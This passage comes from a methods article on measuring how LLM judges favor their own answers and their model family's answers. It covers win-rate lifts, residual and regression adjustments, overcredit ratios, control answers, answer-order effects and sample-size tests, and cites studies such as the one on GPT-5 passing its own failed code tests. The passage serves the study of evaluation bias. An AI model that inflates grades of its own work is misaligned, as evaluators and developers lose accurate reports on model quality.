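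A second experiment shows how strongly the win rate depends on quality. The same eight models played the physician in 200 simulated consultations, and the judges ranked the conversations after two, four, six and eight turns. Qwen3.5-122B had the best overall rank after two turns and the worst after eight. The win rate it gave itself fell from 72.6% to 29.9%, while its Answer Rank Bias fell only from +0.62 to +0.41. The average bias over all eight judges was between +0.53 and +0.62 at every length. This is about half the figure for single answers, so favoritism depends on the task even with the same judges.

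To measure family favoritism, Ansari and colleagues compared the ranks a family's two answers got from its own two judges with the ranks they got from the other six judges. The difference was +1.27 positions. In half of the same-family verdicts, the judge was ranking its own answer.

Judges appear to favor their siblings' answers too. If they favored only their own, including the sibling verdicts would have cut the average to about 0.6. If both averages weight all models equally, they imply that a judge raised its sibling's answer by about 1.2 positions and its own by about 1.4, compared with judges from other families. This is a rough inference from two published averages. Ansari and colleagues say that separating the two preferences would take more models per family and repeated answers from each model.

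It is also less clear who is right here than in the study by Awuni and colleagues, because Ansari and colleagues published before finishing their blinded physician review. If physicians rated Sol's answers as highly as Sol did, part of the +2.94 would reflect good judgment. That seems unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because each of the eight judges rated its own answers higher than the other judges did, and they can't all have the best answer.

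### Separating generosity from preference

Rankings and pairwise verdicts automatically remove the effect of a judge's general generosity. With scores, the a_j terms are no longer zero, so generosity affects the column comparison.

In the medical study, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, on a scale from 0 to 5, yet ranked them 2.22 positions higher. A judge that scores all answers strictly, but its own less strictly, would produce this pattern.

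The fix is to subtract both averages from each cell. For a grid of scores, the part specific to judge j and candidate c is

$$\gamma_{jc} = P(j,c) - \bar{P}_{j\cdot} - \bar{P}_{\cdot c} + \bar{P}$$

where the three averages are those of the judge's row, the candidate's column and the whole grid. What remains for a judge and its own answers is the residual on the diagonal. It is smaller than the lift, because the judge's own verdict is part of the column average. With n judges, the lift after removing generosity is n/(n − 1) times the residual, which for four judges gives the factor of 4/3 above.

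*Composition, Not Conversation* (Sai Teja, Khan and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to eleven open models that answered questions about images, then graded one another's answers and their own against a reference. The most lenient judge passed 72.0% of answers and the strictest 40.4%, so the choice of judge affected a score about as much as the choice of candidate. Once the judge and candidate averages were subtracted, all eleven models had positive residuals for their own answers, with a mean of 2.6 percentage points. Much of that came from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the smallest model, which had a residual of 12.9 points, while the other ten averaged about 1.6.

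The same subtraction can also make apparent favoritism disappear. *DistressBench* (2026), a test of how models support people in crisis, used three judges and 25 candidates. Llama 4 Maverick was a lenient judge, scoring 0.075 above the average judge, which made it seem to favor itself by a wide margin. Its residual for its own family was −0.009. The largest own-family residual, +0.012 for Claude Opus 4.8, was small next to the largest residual between an unrelated judge and candidate, 0.058.

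*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports a similar null result from the smallest possible grid, in which GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 graded their own and each other's answers against a rubric. The two models' scores differed by at most 0.012 under either judge, and neither judge rated its own answers higher, relative to the other model's, than the other judge did. Because the grid has only one model per family, it can't separate self-preference from same-family preference.

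The rubrics may not explain these null results, since Pombal and colleagues found self-preference even with criteria that a program can verify. Detailed rubrics don't guarantee its absence either. In *K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026), three judges scored work on real scientific requests against an eight-part rubric. After an adjustment for how the judges use the scale, GPT-5.6 Sol still rated its own work 0.83 points too high on a scale to 10. It also placed another model from its developer two ranks higher than the other judges did. The comparison uses only two other judges, so one unusual judge could have shifted this figure considerably.

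Some researchers also divide by the spread of the scores. Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, had twelve models write captions for 4,500 images and score all the captions. They standardized the grid of scores first by judge and then by candidate, so each result is in standard deviations. All twelve models had positive scores for themselves, but the sizes are hard to compare. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had the lowest, at 0.49, mainly because an unrelated judge, LLaVA-1.5, gave its captions very low scores, which widened the spread that the method divides by. Without LLaVA-1.5, Qwen's figure rose to 0.93. Subtracting averages without dividing keeps the result in points, although an outlying judge still shifts the averages.

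### Adjusting for quality with a regression

All of these methods use the other judges as the standard. A regression can bring in a standard from outside the grid, and it can estimate self-preference and same-family preference separately. Spiliopoulou and colleagues model the score that judge j gives model m's answer to prompt i. In simplified notation, and for a single quality such as helpfulness, their equation is

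$$Y_{ijm} = \alpha + d_j + \beta_j S_{im} + u_j\,[m = j] + v_{F(j)}\,[m \neq j,\ \text{same family}] + \varepsilon_{ijm}$$

S_im is a human rating of the same answer, d_j is the judge's generosity, and β_j measures how strongly its scores follow the human ones. Each bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. So u_j is the bonus a judge gives its own answers over answers from unrelated models that people rated equally good, and v is the bonus it gives answers from other models in its family.

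Nine models of the Claude 3, GPT-4o and Llama 3 generation answered 596 prompts, and three trained raters scored each of the 5,364 answers on up to six qualities. Estimated self-preference was positive for the GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet but negative for Llama 3 8B. GPT and Claude judges also favored other models in their families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. The bonuses were small in absolute terms, but average scores mostly lay between 0.90 and 1.0, and the 0.02 gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about as large as the self-preference.

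These estimates depend on three main assumptions:

- **The human ratings capture quality.** Noise in them does more than blur the result. Suppose the judge's true β is 0.8, but noisy ratings cut the estimate to 0.4. If the judge's own answers are better than the rest by 0.2, the regression accounts for only 0.08 of the 0.16 points they deserve, and the other 0.08 ends up in u_j as false self-preference. For a judge with weak answers, the error runs the other way and hides real self-preference. This is the flaw of the row comparison in a milder form.
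- **People and judges share their other tastes.** If a judge likes long answers more than the raters do, and also writes long answers, the regression will count its taste for length as self-preference.
- **Scores rise in a straight line with quality.** A judge that squeezes all good answers into the top of the scale violates this.

Spiliopoulou and colleagues tested each of these. The raters' agreement was low by a measure that corrects for chance (0.28 on average, where 1 is perfect), though all three gave the same rating 81% of the time. For one family at a time, the researchers removed its answers from the data and replaced the human rating with the average score from its judges. The main findings held, and they also held with a control for length and with curved instead of straight-line relationships. Leaving out the two weakest models reduced the estimates slightly.

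*Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, instead uses a regression that treats scores from 1 to 10 as ordered categories, so the step from 8 to 9 need not equal the step from 4 to 5. The regression includes a term for each pairing of judge and candidate, much like γ_jc, and gives a range of plausible values for each one. In a simulated example with 50 questions, the ranges for one judge's treatment of the two candidates partly overlapped, and Dubois and colleagues concluded that a firm verdict on self-preference would need more data.

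None of these adjustments fully accounts for question difficulty, which Spiliopoulou and colleagues list among the factors that may still affect their estimates. A model that gets a hard problem wrong may repeat the mistake when it grades its own answer. The other judges would mark the answer down, and the difference in scores would look like favoritism.

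## Separating favoritism from mistakes on hard items

Suppose Alder Large solves a geometry problem and gets 42, but the right answer is 48. It then has to judge its own solution against Birch's, which gives 48. If it works through the problem again and repeats its error, it will pick 42. It would also have picked 42 if Birch had written that answer. The verdict is wrong and helps the judge's own answer, but it isn't favoritism, because it doesn't depend on who wrote the answer.

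A judge from another family won't share Alder Large's favoritism, but it may be just as likely to misjudge the same hard problem. In that case, removing Alder Large from the panel could leave the error in place.

Comparing how often a judge passes its own wrong answers and other models' wrong answers can suggest favoritism where there is none. The judge's own wrong answers are all to questions it failed, while some of the other models' wrong answers are to questions it can solve. Suppose an impartial judge passes 50% of wrong answers to questions it can't solve and 10% of wrong answers to questions it can. It will pass 50% of its own wrong answers. If half of another model's wrong answers are to questions the judge can solve, it will pass 30% of that model's wrong answers, so it will pass its own 1.67 times as often.

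### Tasks with an answer key

In mathematics, coding and multiple-choice tests, a program can check which answers are right, so nobody has to estimate their quality. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had eleven judges from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families compare their own answers with those of seven other models. The tasks were 500 math problems (MATH500), 1,000 multiple-choice questions (MMLU) and a set of short programming exercises. The judges saw every pair in both orders.

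If exactly one of the two answers is right, a judge that picks its own is either correct or showing what the study calls harmful self-preference. To measure the harmful kind, the researchers take only the questions that judge J got wrong and opponent G got right. Call this set W_G, and let M be the number of opponents. The rate is

$$H_J = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{G} \frac{\text{questions in } W_G \text{ where } J \text{ picks its own answer}}{\text{all questions in } W_G}$$

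The results for Qwen2.5-72B, the strongest judge on MATH500, show why it is worth separating favoritism from mistakes on hard items. When exactly one answer was right and Qwen2.5-72B picked its own, it was correct about 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the opponent's was right, it still picked its own 86% of the time. Both figures are possible because it rarely got a problem wrong. The 86% is an average across opponents, with a rate of 53% against GPT-4o and 100% against each of five weaker models. Those five seldom solve a problem that Qwen2.5-72B misses, so each 100% probably reflects very few problems.

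Stronger models tended to have higher harmful rates on the math and multiple-choice questions, though Llama 3.3 70B's rate on MATH500 was only 34%. The answer key shows which answer was better, but the harmful rate still includes mistakes as well as favoritism. For example, a judge that picked one of the two answers at random would have a harmful rate of 50%.

### The overcredit ratio

Pombal and colleagues add a comparison with other models' failures. Let O(J,G) be the share of candidate G's failed criteria that judge J wrongly marks as met, and let U_J be the set of candidates from other families. The overcredit ratio is

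$$R_J = \frac{O(J,J)}{\frac{1}{|U_J|}\sum_{G \in U_J} O(J,G)}$$

A judge that is equally lenient with every model has a ratio of 1, however lenient it is. In the version that measures same-family preference, the numerator is the judge's average rate for the other models in its family.

The ratio was computed for twelve models on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark in which models write programs and hidden tests check them. For each of 5,685 tests, the judge had to answer yes or no to whether a program passed. GPT-5's own programs failed 337 tests, but GPT-5 as judge marked 128 of those (38.0%) as passed. Its mean rate of this error on programs by the ten unrelated models was 1.88%, which gives a ratio of about 20.

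| Judge | Share of its own failed tests it passed | Share of unrelated models' failed tests it passed | Overcredit ratio | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.15 | 36.1 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 5.97 | 16.6 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 38.0% | 22.3% | 1.71 | 15.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52.3% | 50.9% | 1.03 | 1.4 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.83 | −1.3 |

The ratio needs care because it grows quickly when a judge makes few mistakes about other models. GPT-5 and Claude Haiku passed the same share of their own failed tests, and their ratios differ only because GPT-5 made fewer mistakes about other models. Haiku and gpt-oss-120B (an open-weight model from OpenAI) have nearly the same difference in points, but gpt-oss-120B's ratio is more than three times as high. Reporting both the ratio and the difference is safer.

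Eight of the twelve judges had ratios clearly above 1 on LiveCodeBench. On IFEval, which checks simple instructions such as avoiding commas, eleven of the twelve had ratios above 1, but the statistical evidence was strong for only two. GPT-5's ratio of 1.47 on IFEval comes from passing 7 of just 32 failed criteria, and its 95% interval runs from 0.48 to 2.53.

One of the family results suggests that difficulty may play a part. As a judge, gpt-oss-120B had a ratio of 5.97 for its own failures but 8.95 for GPT-5's. It was likely more generous to GPT-5 because GPT-5's mistakes are harder to spot, since self-preference can't explain why a judge would favor another model over itself.

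### Checking the ratio against difficulty

Pombal and colleagues used the average accuracy of all twelve judges on each program to measure how hard it was to judge. About 65% of GPT-5's failed tests came from programs on which the judges averaged below 70% accuracy, compared with 19% for Gemma 3 4B, the weakest candidate. Better models leave mistakes that are harder to catch, which should inflate their ratios.

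The researchers then recalculated the ratios within bands of similar difficulty. If difficulty alone explained the ratios, each should have fallen to about 1. GPT-5's ratio was 13.7 where the judges averaged 50–60% accuracy, 14.7 at 60–70% and 7.4 at 70–80%. It was zero at 80–90%, where GPT-5 had few failures of its own and, as a judge, passed none of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratio stayed between 1.3 and 2.8 in these bands. The result for gpt-oss-120B is less clear, because its ratio was only 1.1 in the hardest of the four bands and the interval included 1. Difficulty seems to explain part of GPT-5's original ratio of 20, but far from all of it.

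A weakness of this check is that it uses average difficulty. A program that most judges assess easily may still confuse the judge that wrote it, for instance if that judge misread the problem.

A closer comparison pairs GPT-5 with one similarly capable model at a time, using only the tests that both failed. GPT-5's ratio was then 7.1 against gpt-oss-120B, 5.5 against Claude Sonnet and 12.3 against Qwen 3 235B. Each comparison used between 209 and 247 tests. The intervals are wide, but their lower ends are all about 3 or higher. Because both programs fail the same test, the question is equally hard for both models, but their mistakes can still differ. If GPT-5 misunderstood the problem when writing its program, it may be more likely to accept its own bug than another model's.

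### A control answer to the same question

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, a paper at the ICML conference, make this kind of matching the basis of their measurement. Their method works as follows:

1. Find a question on which the judge's answer was wrong, or worse than the answer of a reference model.
2. Find a third model whose answer to the same question also lost to the reference model's answer. This is the control answer.
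3. Ask the judge to compare its own answer with the reference answer, in both orders, and record the average probability that it votes for its own.
4. Replace the judge's answer with the control answer and repeat. If several control answers are available, average the results.
5. Subtract the control probability from the judge's probability of voting for itself, and average the difference over all questions.

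For question x, let P_own be the probability that the judge prefers its own answer to the reference answer, and P_control the probability that it prefers the control answer to the same reference answer. The difference is

$$\Delta(x) = P_{\text{own}}(x) - P_{\text{control}}(x)$$

A judge that guesses on hard questions will vote for its own losing answer about as often as for the other losing answer, so the difference between the two rates will be near zero. The difference will be positive if the judge favors its own work.

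Qwen2.5-3B's apparent self-preference on MATH500 disappears when its votes for its own wrong answers are compared with its votes for other models' wrong answers. It voted for its own 48.1% of the time and for the others slightly more often, a difference of −1.5 points. Qwen2.5-72B still shows self-preference after this comparison. It voted for its own wrong answers 54.1% of the time, 20.0 points more than for other models' wrong answers. That estimate comes from only 20 cases, but the same judge also had differences of 19.3 points on the multiple-choice questions and 10.3 points on the programming exercises.

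Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier sets of experiments in this way, using 37,448 comparisons. On average, the control accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference. In 44% of the experiments, the remaining effect was zero or negative, and half lost statistical significance. When judging news summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo were 18 to 23 points less likely to vote for their own inferior summaries than for the controls.

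The 89.6% figure is the plain mean of the published reductions, leaving out the news summaries. Each reduction is a share of the raw rate at which judges vote for their own inferior answers, and even a judge that picked at random would have a raw rate of 50%. The mean also counts a negative difference as a reduction of more than 100%. Capping each reduction at 100% lowers the mean to about 85%, so most of the raw rate still has nothing to do with authorship, but the average is a poor guide to any particular judge.

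The choice of control answers could also distort the result. If they come from the judge's own family, same-family preference will raise the control rate and hide some favoritism. Roytburg and colleagues found that using only controls from other families made little difference. To address cases like Alder Large, which would pick 42 whoever wrote it, they also ran a version in which the control had to reach the same wrong final answer as the judge. Averaged over the three tasks with answer keys, Qwen2.5-72B's difference fell from 12.8 to 7.9 points, still about three times its standard error, while Llama 3.3 70B's rose from 4.4 to 13.5. These two judges apparently respond to something in their own answers besides the conclusion, such as how they set out the reasoning.

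### Where the findings conflict

The main figures from Roytburg and colleagues and from Pombal and colleagues measure different things, so they can differ without contradicting each other. The overcredit ratio is already divided by the judge's errors on other models' answers. The 89.6% is the share of a raw rate that disappears after a similar correction.

A rough calculation makes them comparable. For each judge in Pombal and colleagues' data, dividing its error rate on unrelated models' failures by its error rate on its own failures gives the share of the raw rate that ordinary mistakes could explain. The average over the twelve judges is 89% on IFEval, almost the same as Roytburg and colleagues' figure, and 68% on LiveCodeBench. For GPT-5 on LiveCodeBench, it is only 5%. These shares are approximate because the questions aren't matched here, but they show that one judge can have extreme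 favoritism even when the average share is high.

The two studies disagree about how much difficulty explains. Roytburg and colleagues attribute most of the earlier evidence to judges' uncertainty, while Pombal and colleagues conclude that self-preference persists after controlling for capability. Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of judges. Most of those in the ICML paper were small or medium-sized open models, and the larger Qwen models still showed some of the largest effects. GPT-5 is stronger than any of them. The formats also differ, since only Roytburg and colleagues' judges had a better answer for comparison.

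It would therefore be a mistake to discount a strong judge's favoritism by 90%, or to assume that other judges are as partial as GPT-5 was on code. A control program with the same bug as GPT-5's own program would settle the question for GPT-5, but neither study tested one.

Controls also make the benefit of a popular remedy, letting the judge reason before it answers, look less consistent. Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning cut Qwen2.5-32B's harmful rate on MATH500 from 71% to 56%. A version of the model trained to reason at length had a rate of 35%. With the control answer subtracted, reasoning lowered Qwen2.5-32B's difference on MATH500 from 12.4 to 8.3 points but raised Qwen2.5-14B's from −2.8 to 18.4.

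Pombal and colleagues saw something similar on IFEval, where setting Claude Sonnet 4.5 to high reasoning effort raised its accuracy from 84% to 92% and its overcredit ratio from 0.98 to 1.63. The intervals overlap, so the increase in the ratio is uncertain. But an increase is quite possible if reasoning removes more of a judge's errors about other models than about itself. The judge then makes fewer harmful mistakes, but a larger share of the remaining ones benefit its own answers.

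### A reference panel for work without an answer key

Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues warned in *Beyond the Surface* against comparing a judge's scores for its own answers with its scores for others' answers. Because most work given to model judges has no answer key, they use a panel of outside judges as a substitute. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 vote on which of two answers is better. A judge's bias score is the win rate it gives its own answers minus the win rate the panel gives them.

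Qwen2.5-72B gave its own answers a 52.3% win rate against Llama 3.1 70B's, while the reference panel gave them 54.5%, so Qwen, if anything, underrated its own answers. Without the reference panel, Qwen would have appeared to favor itself slightly, because the Llama judge gave Qwen's answers a 50.0% win rate.

In the model behind this score, δ is the difference in quality between the two answers, b is the judge's bias toward its own, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The score estimates

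$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sigma(\delta + b) - \sigma(\delta)\right]$$

Because σ flattens out near 0 and 1, the same bias changes the win rate less when one model wins most comparisons. The reasoning model QwQ-32B gave itself a 93.0% win rate where the reference gave 92.4%, a score of 0.6 points. Another reasoning model, a Qwen model trained on output from DeepSeek-R1, gave itself 53.8% against a reference of 49.0%, a score of 4.8 points. The second score is eight times the first, but the difference in odds is much smaller: QwQ-32B raised its own odds by about 9% and the other judge by about 21%.

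A reference panel corrects for quality but not for a judge's inability to tell which answer is better. The very small Qwen2.5-0.5B had a self-preference score of 41.7 points against Llama 3.1 70B, compared with 2.1 for Qwen2.5-14B. Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues concluded that larger models have less self-preference. But a judge that guesses will pick its own answers about 50% of the time, and if they deserve to win only 8% of the time, it will score 42 points without any favoritism. Roytburg and colleagues reused the same answers and found this pattern. The 0.5B model voted for its own inferior answers 49.8% of the time and for the controls just as often. After the correction, the larger models showed *more* self-preference, with 9.2 points for the 14B model and 11.9 for the 32B.

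Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues' score is a net figure, so cases where a judge overlooks its own better answer can offset cases where it favors its own worse one. The control-answer method counts only the second kind of case.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, first screen out judges that guess. A judge has to pick the better answer in at least 80% of pairs whose quality scores differ by 2.5 points or more on a 10-point scale. They then measure how often it picks its own answer in pairs of nearly equal quality, and subtract a baseline measured on pairs that don't include its answers. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro supply the quality scores and have no other role. "Nearly equal" means within 0.25 points, but the two models' scores differed by more than that on over half of the answers, so some of the supposedly equal pairs are probably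 not equal. The screen uses easy pairs, so passing it doesn't guarantee that a judge is competent on close ones.

A reference panel is worth checking against people. On 100 pairs of Llama answers, Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues' panel gave the larger model a 66% win rate, and human annotators gave it 63%. The panel and the annotators agreed on only 74 of the pairs, but most of their disagreements canceled out in the total. This makes the panel more trustworthy for estimating an overall win rate than for identifying which answers a judge got wrong.

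### When the favored family is on the reference panel

Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues deliberately chose reference judges from different families than the judges they tested. If a reference judge comes from the same family as the tested judge, the standard will include some of the favoritism, and the measurement will miss that part.

Pombal and colleagues used HealthBench, which has 5,000 medical conversations and over 48,000 criteria, such as whether an answer recommends emergency care. No program can check these criteria, so the reference was a majority vote of five judges, one from each family in the study. Suppose GPT-5 wrongly passes one of its own answers, and the four judges from other families split evenly. The fifth judge, gpt-oss-120B, is from GPT-5's family and casts the deciding vote. If it shares GPT-5's bias toward their family, the reference will also pass the answer, and GPT-5's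 error will count as a correct verdict.

To avoid this, the researchers rebuilt the reference for each tested judge without any model from that judge's family. GPT-5's overcredit ratio rose from 1.54 to 1.67. The ratio for gpt-oss-120B rose from 1.00 to 1.26, so a judge that had looked impartial turned out to favor itself. The other ten judges' ratios changed by 0.02 or less, although four of them had also been on the reference panel. Including a judge on the reference panel doesn't always hide its favoritism, but there is no way to know in advance when it will.

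Difficulty also matters on HealthBench. With the original reference, GPT-5's ratio fell from 1.54 to 1.38 when the comparison included only candidates of similar quality. It was between 1.30 and 1.46 on criteria that both GPT-5 and one comparable model had failed. With similar candidates, Qwen 3 235B's ratio fell from 1.12 to 0.95 and Claude Haiku's rose from 0.90 to 1.13, so whether these two judges appear to favor themselves depends on the comparison.

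The remaining judges can still be wrong after the family is left out. The five reference judges scored only a little above 0.6 out of a possible 1 on HealthBench's own test for judges. GPT-5 was also the strongest candidate on the benchmark, so it may have recognized some good answers that the reference panel marked as failing.

The medical rankings by Ansari and colleagues have a milder version of this problem, because one of the seven judges that set the standard comes from the same family as the tested judge. Judges there also seemed to favor answers from other models in their own family, so the published average bias of 1.22 positions probably understates how far a judge departs from judges outside its family.

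## Answer order, sample size and the standard for "removed"

A judge's verdict can depend on which answer comes first. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, judges picked the first answer in about 78% of comparisons. If an experimenter always listed Alder's answer first, judges like these would seem to favor Alder even if they had no preference for that family.

Randomizing the order keeps position bias from skewing the overall average, since each family's answer comes first about half the time. But with only one verdict per pair, we can't tell whether the judge preferred the answer or its position, so the judge has to see each pair in both orders.

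Repeating a comparison in the same order is no substitute for swapping the answers. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges and found that Gemini 2.5 Flash gave very stable verdicts on repeated runs (0.988 on a scale where 1 is perfect), yet the share of wins it gave to one slot was 12.5 points from an even split. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the difference was only 0.2 points, so replacing a judge with another from the same family can greatly change the order effect. The preferred slot also varies. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 nearly always chose the second answer when order decided its verdict.

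Newer judges are generally less affected by answer order, but they still reverse some verdicts when the answers are swapped. Across 16 judges, Norman and colleagues found median reversal rates of 9% on one benchmark and 17% on a harder one.

### Reversals that noise can't explain

Swapping the order of the answers changed the winner far more often with Awuni and colleagues' judges, in 55.4% of pairs overall. The rate was 78.8% for the Gemma judge, 53.4% for Yi, 47.3% for Llama and 42.1% for Qwen.

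A judge that ignores position will still reverse some verdicts if it wavers between two close answers. Suppose it picks answer A with probability p each time it sees the pair, independently of its previous choice. It can pick A and then B, or B and then A, so the probability of a reversal is

$$R_{\text{noise}} = 2p(1-p) \le 0.5$$

The maximum comes at p = 0.5, when the judge chooses at random. Letting p vary from pair to pair doesn't raise the maximum, because an average of rates of at most 50% is also at most 50%. Independent noise therefore can't explain Gemma's 78.8%.

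Now suppose a judge ignores content and picks the first answer with probability q. The winner changes whenever the judge picks the same slot both times, which happens with probability

$$R_{\text{position}} = q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

This is never below 50%, and it reaches 100% if the judge always picks the same slot. Gemma's rate corresponds to q of about 0.88 and Yi's to about 0.63. The evidence on Yi is weaker because its rate over 1,164 pairs is only about two standard errors above 50%, even if the pairs are independent.

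A rate below 50% doesn't rule out an order effect. In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) re-ran four small open-weight judges on the same 100 pairs. Repeating the original order changed no verdicts, while swapping the answers changed 19 to 47, depending on the judge. The judges ran without random sampling, so identical repeats were expected. Some of the pairs may have been so close that any trivial change to the prompt would have flipped the verdict.

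Order effects can also be mistaken for favoritism. The Gemma judge alone disagreed with Awuni and colleagues' balanced four-judge panel on 58.3% of comparisons. Extreme favoritism could explain that rate, but so could order effects, because a judge that chooses answers mostly by their position would disagree with almost any reference.

### What counting reversals as ties hides

When a judge's verdict reverses with the answer order, averaging the two orders, as Awuni and colleagues did, turns the pair into a tie. This removes the effect of position, but it also removes any sign of favoritism on that pair. Suppose Alder's judge follows position on 60% of pairs and, on the other 40%, gives Alder 20 points more support than the other judges do. The measured lift across all pairs is only 0.4 × 20, or 8 points.

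The right figure for a panel that also averages both orders is 8 points, because the judge adds that much to its own verdicts. But a new prompt that stops the judge from choosing answers by their position could raise the measured favoritism without changing the judge's underlying preferences. Comparisons between panels should therefore treat answer order the same way for every panel.

When Awuni and colleagues kept only the pairs with the same winner in both orders, the lift rose from 0.067 to 0.211. The higher figure is not a reliable estimate of favoritism without the order effect, partly because keeping only these pairs changes the mix of judges. The reversal rates imply that about 670 of the Qwen judge's pairs remain but only about 250 of Gemma's.

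Second, keeping only consistent verdicts exaggerates a preference even when position has no effect. Suppose a judge picks its family's answer with probability 0.6 each time, 10 points above an even split. It picks that answer twice in 36% of pairs and the rival's twice in 16%. Among consistent pairs, its family wins 36/52, or 69%, 19 points above an even split. Awuni and colleagues therefore treat 0.211 as a sensitivity check, not a corrected estimate.

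Rankings need a different approach, since eight answers have 40,320 possible orders. Ansari and colleagues randomized the order for each judge and question, estimated how much each position shifted the ranks, and subtracted that effect. The average bias they measured stayed at 1.22 positions.

### Counting prompts instead of verdicts

Each of the 194 prompts in Awuni and colleagues' study produced 48 judgments. An unusually good Qwen answer affects all 24 judgments that include it. Treating those 24 as independent would make the results look more certain than they are.

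In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), ten judges voted on 100 pairs of answers. Treating the votes as 1,000 independent observations gave a z-score of 2.03, just above the usual significance threshold of 1.96. Using one average per pair gave a z-score of 1.52, which is below the threshold.

A bootstrap by prompt avoids the error by keeping related verdicts together:

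1. Draw 194 prompts at random from the original 194, allowing repeats.
2. Keep all 48 judgments for each prompt drawn, and recalculate the lift.
3. Repeat this many times (Awuni and colleagues did it 2,000 times) and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

A permutation test instead shows how large a lift could arise if the judge's family made no difference. It repeatedly shuffles which judge gave which set of verdicts within each prompt, recalculating the lift each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a lift at least as large as the real one. With 5,000 permutations, Awuni and colleagues got a p-value of 0.0002, or one in 5,000.

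Neither method makes up for having few prompts. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) used 20 items, and the p-value for one effect was 0.025 by the standard formula but 0.18 by a bootstrap over items. Arawjo's *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found in simulations that bootstrap intervals are often unreliable with fewer than 100 items.

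If a judge sees many items in one context, the unit to resample is the whole batch. In *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, Li and Ding (2026) had judges accept or reject 30 research proposals at a time. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of proposals that followed a rejection and 66.6% of those that followed an acceptance. Under their model, simple averages can misstate the difference between two groups of items even when the order is random, and collecting more batches doesn't correct the error.

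Resampling prompts also doesn't measure how the results would change with other families. Removing Qwen as a judge lowers Awuni and colleagues' lift from 0.067 to 0.037, while removing any other judge raises it to between 0.071 and 0.091.

### How many questions a test needs

Ansari and colleagues calculated that they needed about 119 paired observations to detect an effect of 0.30 standard deviations. This assumes a 5% two-sided significance level and 90% power, meaning a 90% chance of detecting an effect of that size. Each observation here is one question, with the judge's score for its own answer paired with the other judges' average for the same answer. The usual approximation is

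$$N \approx \left(\frac{1.96 + 1.28}{d}\right)^2$$

where d is the effect in standard deviations. For d = 0.30 it gives 117, and a small-sample correction brings this to 119.

If averaging five judges leaves a fifth of the effect, d falls to 0.06. With the same variance, the test then needs 25 times as many questions, or about 2,900.

The number of questions needed depends heavily on the size of the initial bias. Ansari and colleagues' published intervals imply a bias of about 2.3 standard deviations for GPT-5.6 Sol and about 0.27 for Qwen3.8-27B. Detecting a fifth of that bias would take about 50 questions for Sol and about 3,700 for Qwen.

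Averaging usually reduces the variance as well. It divides one judge's variance by the effective panel size, n/(1 + (n − 1)γ), where γ is the correlation between the judges' errors. For five judges and a surviving effect of 0.06 of one judge's standard deviation, the number of questions needed is:

| Correlation between judges | Variance compared with one judge | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 580 |
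| 0.21 | 37% | 1,070 |
| 0.39 | 51% | 1,500 |
| 0.56 | 65% | 1,890 |
| 1 | 100% | 2,920 |

The middle three correlations are realistic examples. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.21 among ten open-weight judges and 0.56 among GPT, Claude and Grok judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* reports 0.39. The correlation in a favoritism test could differ, so it is worth estimating from a pilot.

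Comparing a panel with and without the family's judge is easier if the panel averages scores. In a panel of n judges, including that judge then changes the score on every question by exactly 1/n of the difference between its score and the others' average. This divides both the effect and its standard deviation by n, so d stays at 0.30 and 119 questions are still enough. However, the comparison shows only what this judge adds and would miss any favoritism among the others. The same calculation doesn't work for majority voting, because removing a judge leaves many verdicts unchanged and flips others.

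### Why a non-significant result isn't enough

Suppose a panel leaves favoritism of 0.06 standard deviations, and the experimenter tests for it on 119 questions. About nine in ten such studies would find no significant favoritism. Using fewer questions would make it even harder to detect, so the panel would look even better.

Equivalence testing presumes that an effect large enough to matter exists unless the data reject it. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017), a guide for psychologists, describes the standard procedure, two one-sided tests. The experimenter first chooses the largest tolerable effect, Δ. One test must then reject a true effect of Δ or more, and the other must reject one of −Δ or less. At the 5% level, this is the same as requiring the whole 90% confidence interval to lie between −Δ and Δ. Using a 95% interval is stricter. The lower limit matters here because a panel could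 overcorrect and penalize the family.

An experimenter has to choose Δ before seeing the data, or they could widen it until the panel passes. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) set a margin of 0.30 points on a 5-point scale in advance to check that people rated altered answers about as good as the originals. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested whether giving two versions of a judge the same facts would bring their scores closer. They were more cautious, and reported that their data excluded effects of 0.143 standard deviations or more. This doesn't establish that smaller effects are harmless.

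Equivalence tests also need large samples. If the true effect is zero, Lakens's formula gives about 1,080 paired observations for a tolerance of 0.10 standard deviations and 90% power. If the panel leaves favoritism equal to half that tolerance, the same formula for a one-sided test gives about 3,400.

### Choosing a tolerance

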